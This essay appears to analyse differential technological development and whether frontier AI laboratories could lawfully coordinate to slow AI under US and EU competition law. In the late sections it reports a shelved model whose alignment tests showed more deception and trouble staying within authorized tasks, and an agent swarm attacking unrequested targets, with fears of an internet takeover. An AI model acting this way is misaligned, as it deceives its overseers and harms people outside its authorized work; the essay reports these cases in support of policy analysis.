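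A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published AI-generated results that slightly weakened confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explained that the attack would need a quantum computer and resources of "astronomical proportions". Anthropic therefore published a weakness that nobody could yet exploit, which gave designers time to respond, but withheld weaknesses in systems that people were using. This fits the principle well. The published results are also a reason for some caution about hurrying, since organizations may have to replace the new standards too. The NSA advised them to make their cryptography easy to replace.

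Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. She argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which gives her some support because a third might do the same, but it doesn't show how soon. If the next developer able to find them is three years behind, slower research at the two leading companies would have given everyone more time to change over, although governments would have had less reason to hurry without the discovery.

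### Finding flaws and repairing them

Ordinary software has a similar problem, because AI can find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose AI tools find 1,000 flaws a month in widely used programs, and maintainers repair 200. After a year, 9,600 known flaws remain unrepaired. If both finding and repairing ran at half speed, the backlog would take two years to reach 9,600. If maintainers could repair 1,000 a month, no backlog would build up.

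Finding flaws more slowly would also shrink the backlog, but the flaws would still be there. That is safer only if attackers don't find them either. Holding back a flaw-finding tool adds little safety if criminals already have one as good, but may add a lot if they don't. A company could also give maintainers the tool some months before everyone else, so that it is used for protection first. Other customers would see this as a delay.

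Buyers will not necessarily pay for things in the safest order. A company can charge for a tool that finds flaws, but a volunteer who repairs a free program may earn nothing, even if thousands of companies depend on it. Buterin complains that funding systems often overlook this background work in favor of visible products. He proposes new ways to fund it, including one in which AI models copy a small human jury's judgments about which projects contributed most to others. More money for repairs would shorten the dangerous period without delaying anything.

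### Can anyone tell which technologies are dangerous?

The principle's history is an awkward example of how hard it is to predict danger. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and that having it early could help with other threats. In particular, it could shorten the time between the invention of tiny self-copying weapons and of a defense against them. Many people who now cite the principle use it to argue that AI should come later.

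Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, wonders whether people's choice of protective technologies depends on which dangers they are discussing. In 2002 the public worried more about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 that had reversed. Nielsen thinks that using superintelligence for protection may prove essential, so he does not simply conclude that the earlier classification of superintelligence as protective was a mistake.

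He lists five other technologies that are hard to classify:

- A country's ability to answer a nuclear attack deters its enemies, but it does so by threatening mass killing.
- A missile shield can protect a country, or make its leaders more willing to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them.
- Vaccines save lives, but an army with its own vaccine could release the disease.
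- Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, might limit global warming or disrupt the rains that farmers rely on.

Nielsen finds that existing technologies are often easy to judge. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly lower risk, and he regards vaccines as protective on balance. It is harder to predict the long-term effects of new technologies, which are the cases the principle was meant for. He recommends that independent people keep checking whether a project still reduces risk.

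One reply is to wait for evidence before deciding. The laboratories could decide what to withhold after they had found the encryption weaknesses, so they did not have to forecast them years ahead. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, supports expanding a technology slowly while people learn whether it is harmful. It also includes protective work that may make a harmful technology safe. This work becomes harder as the technology spreads, which is a second reason to go slowly. But waiting for evidence is a poor plan if the first clear evidence is a disaster.

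Searching widely for protection may also be enough, even without knowing which danger will come next. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that people can't know how risky a technology is until they invent it, but argues that one invention can change the risk of another, so only some orders of invention are dangerous. General protections such as cleaner indoor air or more secure software would help against many threats that nobody has predicted.

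When a technology helps both attackers and defenders, it makes sense to ask who gets it first. If hospital security staff receive a flaw-finding model six months before the public, its use is mainly protective during that time. The question is less useful for a nuclear missile, because the same government holds the missile for both attack and defense.

Research meant to protect people can also speed up the dangerous technology. OpenAI's researchers studied how to train AI systems on human preferences partly to make AI safer, and the method later helped turn language models into popular products. Suppose a research program brings the protection forward from year 7 to year 5, but also brings the dangerous technology forward from year 4 to year 3. The gap shrinks from three years to two, and the chance of disaster falls from 8.7% to 5.9%. The program still helps, though less than its supporters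 may have hoped. If it had brought the dangerous technology forward by three years instead of one, the gap would have grown to four years and the chance of disaster would have risen.

### Will someone else build it anyway?

Buterin accepts that slowing technology down has sometimes worked, as with the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans in 2002, since a ban can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, without an outright ban. He also mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines needed to make advanced chips. The US has pressed the company to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need more than a decade to catch up.

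If protection is on the way, a delay only has to last until it arrives, which is three years in the example of years 4 and 7. But the delay ends as soon as one developer breaks it. Suppose careful laboratories postpone the dangerous technology from year 4 to year 6, but a careless competitor builds it in year 5. The delay then gains only one year, and the chance of disaster falls only to 5.9%, rather than 3%. If the competitor's carelessness also raises the yearly risk from 3% to 5%, the chance of disaster is about 9.8%, higher than if nobody had waited.

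If one developer pauses, a careless competitor can cancel out the benefit by carrying on. Protective work is less vulnerable to this problem, because the competitor cannot undo repairs that a hospital has already made. This is a strong reason to fund protection first when nobody knows whether other developers will cooperate.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that governments may struggle to coordinate a delay of all risky technologies. Delaying only AI by another year might still reduce the total risk, because AI probably carries the largest single danger. But each further year of safety research would probably achieve less than the one before, and in the meantime somebody might develop another dangerous technology that advanced AI could have helped people survive. A delay of hundreds of years would therefore probably be unwise, even for someone who thinks AI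 is the greatest threat.

### Who chooses the order?

Whoever decides which technologies to hold back may be wrong or self-interested. Bostrom thought that advances helping attack and defense equally could be good for security if "countries we identify as responsible" made them, but most governments would count their own country as responsible. He also thought surveillance could reduce risk by making rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless it is designed very differently, because governments can use it against their own citizens.

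Like antitrust enforcers, Buterin shares this suspicion of central control. He also takes seriously the complaint that his first essay offered no specific plan for slowing anything down. His critics said that if dangerous AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defenses first. In his 2025 essay, he considers what he would support if they were right.

His first choice is legal liability, which would make people pay for the damage they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. He would put it mainly on users of AI, and also on the companies that develop it or offer it as a service, since many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, to encourage everyone to secure their equipment. That would give a hospital a reason to fix its software, but could also make it pay for an attack in which it was a victim.

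If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips could contain a part that stops them unless three international bodies approve their use every week. The bodies could not approve one company's chips without approving everyone's, so no government could easily exempt its own military.

This pause would be fair but indiscriminate. It would stop a laboratory using those chips to find and repair software flaws as well as one building a more dangerous model. Buterin expects people to use the time well because they would be working with wartime urgency. But if the most important protective work needed the same chips, the pause could delay both protective and dangerous technology and leave the gap between them as wide as before.

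The market also sets an order of development, in which the technologies that earn money soonest tend to come first. Antitrust enforcers can defend that order for most products because buyers chose it and can change their minds. Hospital patients affected by an AI model they never bought have no such choice. A private agreement between laboratories wouldn't give them one either, unless someone outside the companies could check which work had stopped and which had continued.

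## Could slower development of frontier AI count as a benefit under present law?

A laboratory can delay its own model without anyone's permission. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

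Subscribers had to wait, but section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and OpenAI could make this decision alone. The *Buist* plaintiffs might point out that the news came about two weeks after the companies' alleged agreement, but a failed test would give OpenAI a convincing reason of its own to delay.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that one laboratory's pause would achieve much, because each laboratory fears that the others will carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

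Suppose five laboratories each have a fifth of the market for frontier AI. Two of them, A and B, have good evidence that their next models will be able to break into hospital computers, and they want to give hospitals a year to repair their software. They could merge and postpone the next model, or they could stay separate and sign a contract to wait a year before starting training.

### The merger

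In their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. The total for the five laboratories is 2,000 before the merger (5 × 20²) and 2,800 after it (40² + 3 × 20²). The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100, to above 1,800. Officials would also treat the postponed model as a harm to innovation, so A and B would need a strong rebuttal.

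The usual answer is that the merger creates efficiencies. In section 10 of their 2010 guidelines, the agencies agreed to count an efficiency as "cognizable" on three conditions:

1. It is specific to the merger, meaning that the companies would be unlikely to achieve it otherwise.
2. Officials can verify it.
3. It does not arise from "anticompetitive reductions in output or service".

Epstein Becker Green's *Using Efficiencies as a Procompetitive Defense for a Merger* says that the greater the likely harm, the greater the efficiencies must be, and the more of them the companies must pass on to customers. The agencies kept the first two conditions in section 3.3 of the 2023 guidelines, which Cornerstone Research's *Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) discusses as part of the evidence that companies can use in rebuttal. The agencies also required that the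 benefit prevent a loss of competition in the relevant market within a short time, and that it not come from worse terms for the merged company's customers or suppliers.

The first condition is a problem for A and B. Either could postpone its model alone, as OpenAI did, so an official could say that the delay doesn't require a merger. The companies would probably reply that neither dares to wait while the other keeps going. That is believable, but it means the merger would cause the delay by ending competition between them, which breaks the third condition.

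The benefit would also be hard to verify. A and B could show officials their test results and a list of weaknesses in hospital software, but they would find it much harder to show how much a year's delay would lower the chance of an attack, since that depends on what the hospitals and the other three laboratories do. The agencies warned in 2010 that research efficiencies are generally harder to verify than others and may result from reduced output.

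The third condition is the main barrier. If a merged company closes a factory because it no longer has to compete, the condition sensibly stops it from presenting the savings on wages and electricity as a public benefit. Lawyers for A and B could argue that the agencies wrote the condition to exclude savings of this kind, not reductions in harm to the public.

Even if officials accepted that reading, the benefit would fall outside the market where competition was lost. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks argued that their merger would help them compete with New York banks for large loans and bring business to Philadelphia. The Supreme Court refused to let gains in one market make up for losses in another. It added that a merger that substantially lessens competition remains illegal even if it looks beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic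 debits and credits", and safer hospitals would be a social credit of this kind.

A and B could claim some safety benefits from merging. If combining their testing tools cut safety testing from six months to four without missing more faults, customers would get an equally safe model two months sooner, and officials could count that as a benefit. Officials could not count extra time for safety work if the merger provided it by removing a competitor.

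### The agreement

A longer paper, Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), applies section 1 to four versions of a pause proposed by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the models and made them safe enough.

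| Version | What the laboratories promise | Risk under section 1, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Each promises the others to pause when any model fails | Considerable, possibly under the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one laboratory's failed test still stops another's work |
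| Legal requirement | Nothing, because a law requires the pause | None |

A and B's contract is a pausing agreement, but it is riskier than the version in the table because no failed test triggers it. An effective pause would also be easy to prove because, as Felstead points out, a credible one needs firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement between competitors.

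If the judge applied the per se rule, A and B would have no chance to explain about the hospitals. Under the rule of reason, they would have to offer a procompetitive justification, and *National Society of Professional Engineers* would be an obstacle.

### What the engineers argued

Under the engineers' society's code of ethics, a client was supposed to choose an engineer by reputation and qualifications before discussing the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the client could start again with another engineer.

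The safety argument was serious. Engineering fees made up only about 5% of construction costs, but an engineer's decisions could affect most of the rest, and a badly designed building can kill people. An engineer who won the job with a very low bid might spend too little time on the design.

Justice Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But a client who cared about safety could decide not to ask for bids or pay more for a better engineer. The society had made that decision for every client, on simple and complicated projects alike. Stevens held that the rule of reason does not allow a defense based on the assumption that "competition itself is unreasonable". The Court also upheld an order that barred the society from officially calling competitive bidding unethical.

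A and B would apply the engineers' argument to speed instead of price, saying that rivalry pushes developers to build models before anyone can make them safe. A judge would probably answer that customers can choose a more cautious laboratory and that Congress can regulate all laboratories.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The risk to third parties is a smaller difference than it seems, because most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer. Bystanders were therefore already part of the society's case, and it still lost. But Stevens relied on clients being able to choose safety for themselves, and hospital patients cannot choose which AI models criminals use. Engineers also needed state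 licenses and had to follow building codes, whereas AI developers can generally release a model without approval.

The opinion leaves room for some restrictions. Stevens wrote that ethical rules may sometimes promote competition, and that a profession may prohibit deceiving clients but may not ban bidding to prevent deception. In a footnote, he noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how products are marketed, provided that the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were secondary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or itself. He cited a 1970 case in which Wella, a maker of hair products, had tried to keep its professional products out of ordinary shops. A laboratory could similarly restrict a model to trained security staff. But Wella was restricting sales of its own products, not agreeing with a rival to restrict both companies' products.

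Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the engineers should lose but thought Stevens had drawn the rule of reason too narrowly. He wrote that a profession might need some ethical rules that limit competition more than trivially. A and B could quote him, but lower courts have to follow the majority.

### The dentists' X-rays

Eight years later the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an agreement that did not directly concern prices. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dental insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying, to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. A group of dentists agreed not to send them. The dentists argued that X-rays alone give incomplete information, and that insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

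The Court ruled unanimously against the dentists. Justice Byron White treated the X-rays as part of the service that customers wanted, and held that the dentists had agreed not to compete over that service. The FTC did not have to prove that treatment had become more expensive. White also rejected the safety argument. The FTC had found no evidence that insurers' use of X-rays led to worse care, and the dentists could not, as a matter of law, defend their agreement by claiming that better-informed customers would make dangerous choices.

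A and B would likewise be withholding something their customers wanted because they feared how people would use it. Strong evidence of danger would give them a better factual case than the dentists had. But it would not fix their legal argument, because the dentists would have lost on the law whatever the FTC had found.

### Five ways around the problem

A and B could argue that the delay improves quality, because a model trained a year later will be more reliable. Judges do consider quality. In 1993 a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement between MIT and the eight Ivy League universities to give financial aid based only on need. It told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had improved education and widened students' choices. But if customers prefer to wait for a more reliable model, a laboratory can win them over by waiting, even if its rival does not wait.

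The argument is stronger when customers can't judge reliability themselves. In 1999 five Supreme Court justices ruled that courts had to take more than a quick look at limits on dentists' advertising, partly because the limits might protect patients from misleading claims. That reasoning could help defend a shared test that every model must pass before release, but it is a poor defense of a one-year pause in training, which would keep safe improvements from customers along with dangerous ones.

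Developers could also make the pause part of a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call a restriction "ancillary" if it helps such a project succeed. Felstead quotes Judge Easterbrook, who wrote in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985) that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". The case involved two retailers that had built neighboring stores and agreed not to sell certain of each other's products there. Each might have been unwilling to build without that promise.

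Suppose A and B spend four months developing a system for detecting misuse, and agree not to release any new model until the system works. A judge might accept that pause as ancillary to the joint project. If they pause for twelve months, they need another reason for the remaining eight. A plaintiff would point out that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without either agreeing to pause releases.

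In its charter, OpenAI goes further and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks keeping this promise could be an unlawful output restriction. OpenAI could answer that it and the other project were combining their work, though the more fully they combined it, the more the arrangement would resemble a merger. A joint project is the most promising defense under American law, but it covers only as much delay as the project needs.

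The companies could also argue that they are redirecting innovation, not reducing it. Suppose the pause lets them move 300 researchers to safety work. Customers lose 60 units of value because the stronger model is late, but gain 80 from a more secure one. A judge could weigh the loss against the gain because both fall on the same customers.

The plaintiff could propose a less restrictive way to get the same benefit, such as a joint safety program that runs while both companies keep training. A and B would then have to prove that the safety work needed the same researchers or chips as training. If most of the 80 went to hospital patients who were not customers, the judge might not count it. This defense could succeed in principle, but only with unusually good evidence.

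The most natural defense is that the delay protects people outside the market, but this is also the defense American judges are least likely to accept. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had broken the law by jointly refusing new cases until the city raised their pay. The justices reached that conclusion even though they assumed that the higher pay had improved representation.

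Merger officials have slightly more freedom. In 2010 they said they might consider a benefit in another market if no remedy could separate it from the harm. But patients aren't buying protection from anyone, so it is hard to say which market their benefit belongs to. A and B would almost certainly lose if this were their only defense.

Finally, A and B could argue that buyers lost nothing, because no responsible company could have released the model. This argument works when the law already forbids a product. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Canadian medicines because federal law barred their import. The suit had accused drug companies of conspiring to keep the cheaper medicines out of the United States. Frontier AI models face no such general ban, so A and B would have to prove that they would have held the model back on their own.

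GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company may delay a model without an agreement, and failed tests would be strong evidence that it would have done so. But that evidence would also make the contract look pointless, since companies that would both have waited anyway have little reason to promise each other to wait. It also can't justify a ban on training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The argument that the companies would have waited anyway is a good defense to a claim for damages over one model, but a weak defense of a general slowdown. Under the per se rule, a court could condemn the agreement even if it had no effect.

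### Washing machines and the European exception

Article 101(3) of the EU treaty allows an otherwise forbidden agreement if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

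In 1999 the European Commission applied the exception to an agreement organized by CECED, the association of European household appliance makers. Companies that sold more than 95% of Europe's washing machines had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models, which accounted for about a tenth of sales. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because the companies competed partly on energy use.

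The Commission approved the agreement anyway. Buyers would recover the higher price of an efficient machine through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they used it and what they paid for power. The Commission also estimated that society's gain from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In its view, that gain would have given consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

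A and B would find no better precedent than the appliance makers' agreement. Competitors agreed to take products off the market, partly because the products harmed other people, and a competition authority allowed it. But the appliance makers withdrew their worst machines and kept selling better ones, while A and B would withhold their newest and most capable models. The electricity savings were also much easier to calculate than a lower chance of cyberattack.

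The washing machine makers had set a minimum standard and remained free to compete above it. The German carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to clean exhaust better than regulators required. A rule that every model must pass a security test before release would resemble the washing machine agreement, but a rule against training stronger models would be closer to the carmakers' because it would limit a quality that customers pay for.

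The Commission has since become more careful about counting benefits to society. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, it counts them only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers who are harmed. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe cleaner air. The benefit to those consumers must make up for the harm to them.

Overlap should not be hard to show for a danger that threatens everyone. Suppose A and B's pause is worth €100 to each of 450 million Europeans, or €45 billion in total, and 100 million of them subscribe to AI models. The subscribers' share of the benefit is €10 billion. If the delay costs each subscriber €60, they lose €6 billion and the pause passes. If it costs them €120 each, they lose €12 billion and it fails, even though Europe as a whole would be €33 billion better off.

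The condition that restrictions be indispensable gives A and B a better argument than they have in American merger law. The Commission accepts that a company may be unable to make a costly improvement alone if competitors that don't make it will take its customers. A and B could use the same evidence of competitive pressure that worked against them under the merger guidelines. They would still have to show that a full year was necessary and that a narrower promise, such as a pause before release, would not be enough.

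Three laboratories would still be training new models, so the contract would not eliminate competition. But those laboratories might release equally dangerous models, in which case hospitals would gain very little. If all five laboratories joined, the pause would protect hospitals better but would be harder to defend under the fourth condition. The Commission can approve an agreement that covers a whole industry if the companies still compete strongly on something important, as the appliance makers did on price. The laboratories could argue that they still compete on the price and reliability of existing models.

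The Dutch competition authority dealt with a similar problem in 2013, when electricity companies planned to close five old coal-fired power stations together. The authority estimated that the closures would cost electricity buyers about €75 million a year and that cleaner air would be worth about €30 million. It did not count lower carbon dioxide emissions as a benefit, because companies elsewhere in Europe could use the emission permits that the closures freed up. It concluded that the plan did not qualify for the exception. A and B would likewise have difficulty showing a benefit from slower development if another laboratory was about to release a similar model.

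European law therefore lets A and B present the hospitals' safety as a benefit, while American law mostly does not. They would have the best chance with a short pause before release, based on failed tests and on good evidence that competitors could not soon offer the same capability. They probably could not justify a year without training, because they would struggle to show that nothing less would work.

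### The European "theory of benefit"

In its 2026 draft merger guidelines, the Commission introduced a "theory of benefit", the companies' account of how their deal would improve competition and help consumers. Officials would consider it alongside the theory of harm. Companies would no longer have to wait for a preliminary finding of harm before presenting it, according to De Brauw's *Europe's new draft merger guidelines* (2026). Gleiss Lutz notes that they would have to prove the benefit to the same standard the Commission must meet for the harm, "more likely than not".

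The change is smaller than it sounds, because the Commission would still count only benefits that are verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers (Copenhagen Economics, 2026). A and B would again find that meeting one condition made it harder to meet another. A delay that either company could arrange alone is not specific to the merger. If they said that only the merger made the delay possible, they would help the Commission prove its case, since the draft lists a merged company's decision to delay an investment or drop a research project among the harms.

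The draft does leave more room for benefits to society. The Commission would accept "collective benefits" if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the consumers harmed by the merger. Copenhagen Economics notes, however, that nobody has yet tested how officials would weigh these benefits. The companies would have to show that the benefit was larger than the harm, even if they could not calculate the benefit exactly.

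McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control?* adds that companies could rely on "non-use value", which is what customers gain from knowing that a product is better for others. A and B could survey their subscribers. If each subscriber valued the safety of hospitals at €30 and the delay cost them €20, the companies could start to build a case. But the answers would depend heavily on how the survey described the danger, and people may overstate their willingness to accept a delay.

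The timing of benefits would also matter. The Commission explains how to compare effects that arrive at different times, including by discounting later ones, according to White & Case's *The European Commission’s new draft Merger Guidelines*. Suppose a delay costs subscribers €6 billion now and saves them €7 billion in cyberattack damage five years later. At a 5% discount rate, that saving is worth only about €5.5 billion today, too little to outweigh the €6 billion cost.

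A and B could instead dispute the harm by arguing that the model would have been late even without the merger. McDermott reports that officials need not assume present market conditions will continue if they have convincing evidence that those conditions will change. Records made before the companies discussed a merger would be the most persuasive. If they showed that both companies had already postponed the model after failing their own safety tests, the merger would not have caused that delay. The Commission could still object that the merged company would have less reason to finish the model once it was safe.

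Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission has long been able to clear mergers whose benefits outweigh their harm, but had never done so by the time the draft guidelines appeared. In November, Analysis Group (2026) reported that the Commission had still not cleared a deal solely on that ground. An article on Mondaq notes that the Commission accepted some of the benefits claimed for UPS's proposed purchase of the parcel company TNT. It prohibited the deal anyway, but EU judges later annulled that decision on procedural grounds.

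The final guidelines of 7 December 2026 may make such arguments more common. Connect Europe, which represents large telecommunications companies, welcomed them in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe's competitiveness ambitions into economic reality*, but said the "real test" would be whether officials gave benefits real weight in their decisions. Its members want credit for investing more, which fits into merger law much more easily than postponing a product does.

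Britain offers a rare example of officials putting safety and health ahead of competition. Copenhagen Economics describes hospital mergers, including one in Manchester, that the Competition and Markets Authority cleared even though it expected them to reduce competition substantially. The hospitals had shown in detail how they would improve care, and the patients who lost a choice of hospital were among those who would benefit.

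A and B could prepare a similar plan, listing the hospital systems that engineers would repair during the delay and the date by which each would be secure. It would help with verification, especially if many of the hospitals were also customers of A and B. But the Manchester hospitals could not easily have combined their services without merging, while A and B could help hospitals repair their software and still compete.

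## What rule could separate a justified slowdown from a cartel?

In 2026, several groups appealed to different audiences for slower AI development. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Rivals may jointly petition the government, so the letter carried little antitrust risk.

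On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

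A laboratory that did what the five legislators asked in their letter could have broken federal antitrust law. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state can shield companies from that law only if it has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises what the companies do. The legislators' letter did not establish a state policy or provide any supervision.

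### From a waiver to a statute

Anthropic's chief executive published his first essay on the subject nine days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
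3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could give evaluators access without anyone else's agreement, and it committed to doing so. But limiting the rate of progress requires a deal between rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". According to Stan, the waiver Amodei wanted would cover certain safety conversations. Such a narrow waiver would let two laboratories compare failed tests, but a plaintiff could still challenge a promise to slow down.

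His case for pacing depends on what developers would do with the time. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or cyberattacks from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He has a large financial stake in the outcome, which is a good reason for any rule to require evidence from someone else.

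By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

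He also rejected two favors that an industry might want in return for accepting regulation. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Under a waiver, the companies would choose the pace. Under a statute, elected officials would choose it or appoint someone to do so.

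### Why the requests met suspicion

The Trump administration had already praised the speed of AI development. In March, the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch called it "a blessing" that one laboratory's model overtakes another's every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was arguing that antitrust enforcers should leave the industry alone. Six months later, the same enthusiasm for competition was a reason to refuse the industry an exemption.

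FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the first essay within days. He said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out, and with the exemption the companies already in the market could stop competing with one another. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

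The companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption much broader than a waiver for safety conversations. In October the administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

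Critics who want stronger antitrust enforcement were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), who write for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But they also proposed a way to organize safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

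A calculation supports the critics, even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a month on training, and it and all its rivals agree to stop training for three months. The laboratory saves $3 billion but loses $2 billion in sales, because some customers would have paid more for a better model. It gains $1 billion whether its managers feared the next model or only wanted the money. A rule that depended on judging their motives would therefore be easy to abuse.

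### Why a pause that works is easier to condemn

In Alaga and Schuett's plan, several laboratories pause work after a failed test until the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, only public pressure makes a developer stop, and a developer can avoid that pressure by keeping a failed test quiet. A formal agreement removes that option by requiring developers to notify one another and pause. With a mutual auditor, developers don't have to negotiate with one another, but each still knows that the plan depends on the others signing too, just as each film distributor in *Interstate Circuit* knew that the plan there depended on the others joining.

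A penalty clause illustrates Felstead's point that a firmer pause carries more legal risk. Suppose B is waiting, and A would earn $6 billion by waiting too or $10 billion by racing ahead. A promise alone probably won't hold A back. If the contract imposes a $5 billion penalty for cheating, A would earn only $5 billion by racing ahead, so it waits. But a plaintiff can now show the judge a document in which two competitors agreed to punish each other for releasing a product early.

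A pause may never happen even if it would survive in court. Felstead thinks a laboratory's lawyers would worry about years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't. Vague promises carry less legal risk, but they offer hospitals very little.

### Speeding up protection together

Rivals can do a good deal to reduce danger without slowing innovation. In 1993 Congress extended its 1984 law on joint research to cover joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Partners escape the per se rule, and those that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement face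 only actual damages, so a plaintiff who lost $12 could recover $12 instead of $36.

Under this law, laboratories A and B could build a common tool for finding flaws in hospital software, test each other's models, share accident reports and pool chips for safety experiments. In the earlier example, the danger arrives in year 4 and protection in year 7. A joint project that brought the protection forward to year 5 would cut the chance of disaster from 8.7% to 3%, the same reduction as delaying the danger by two years.

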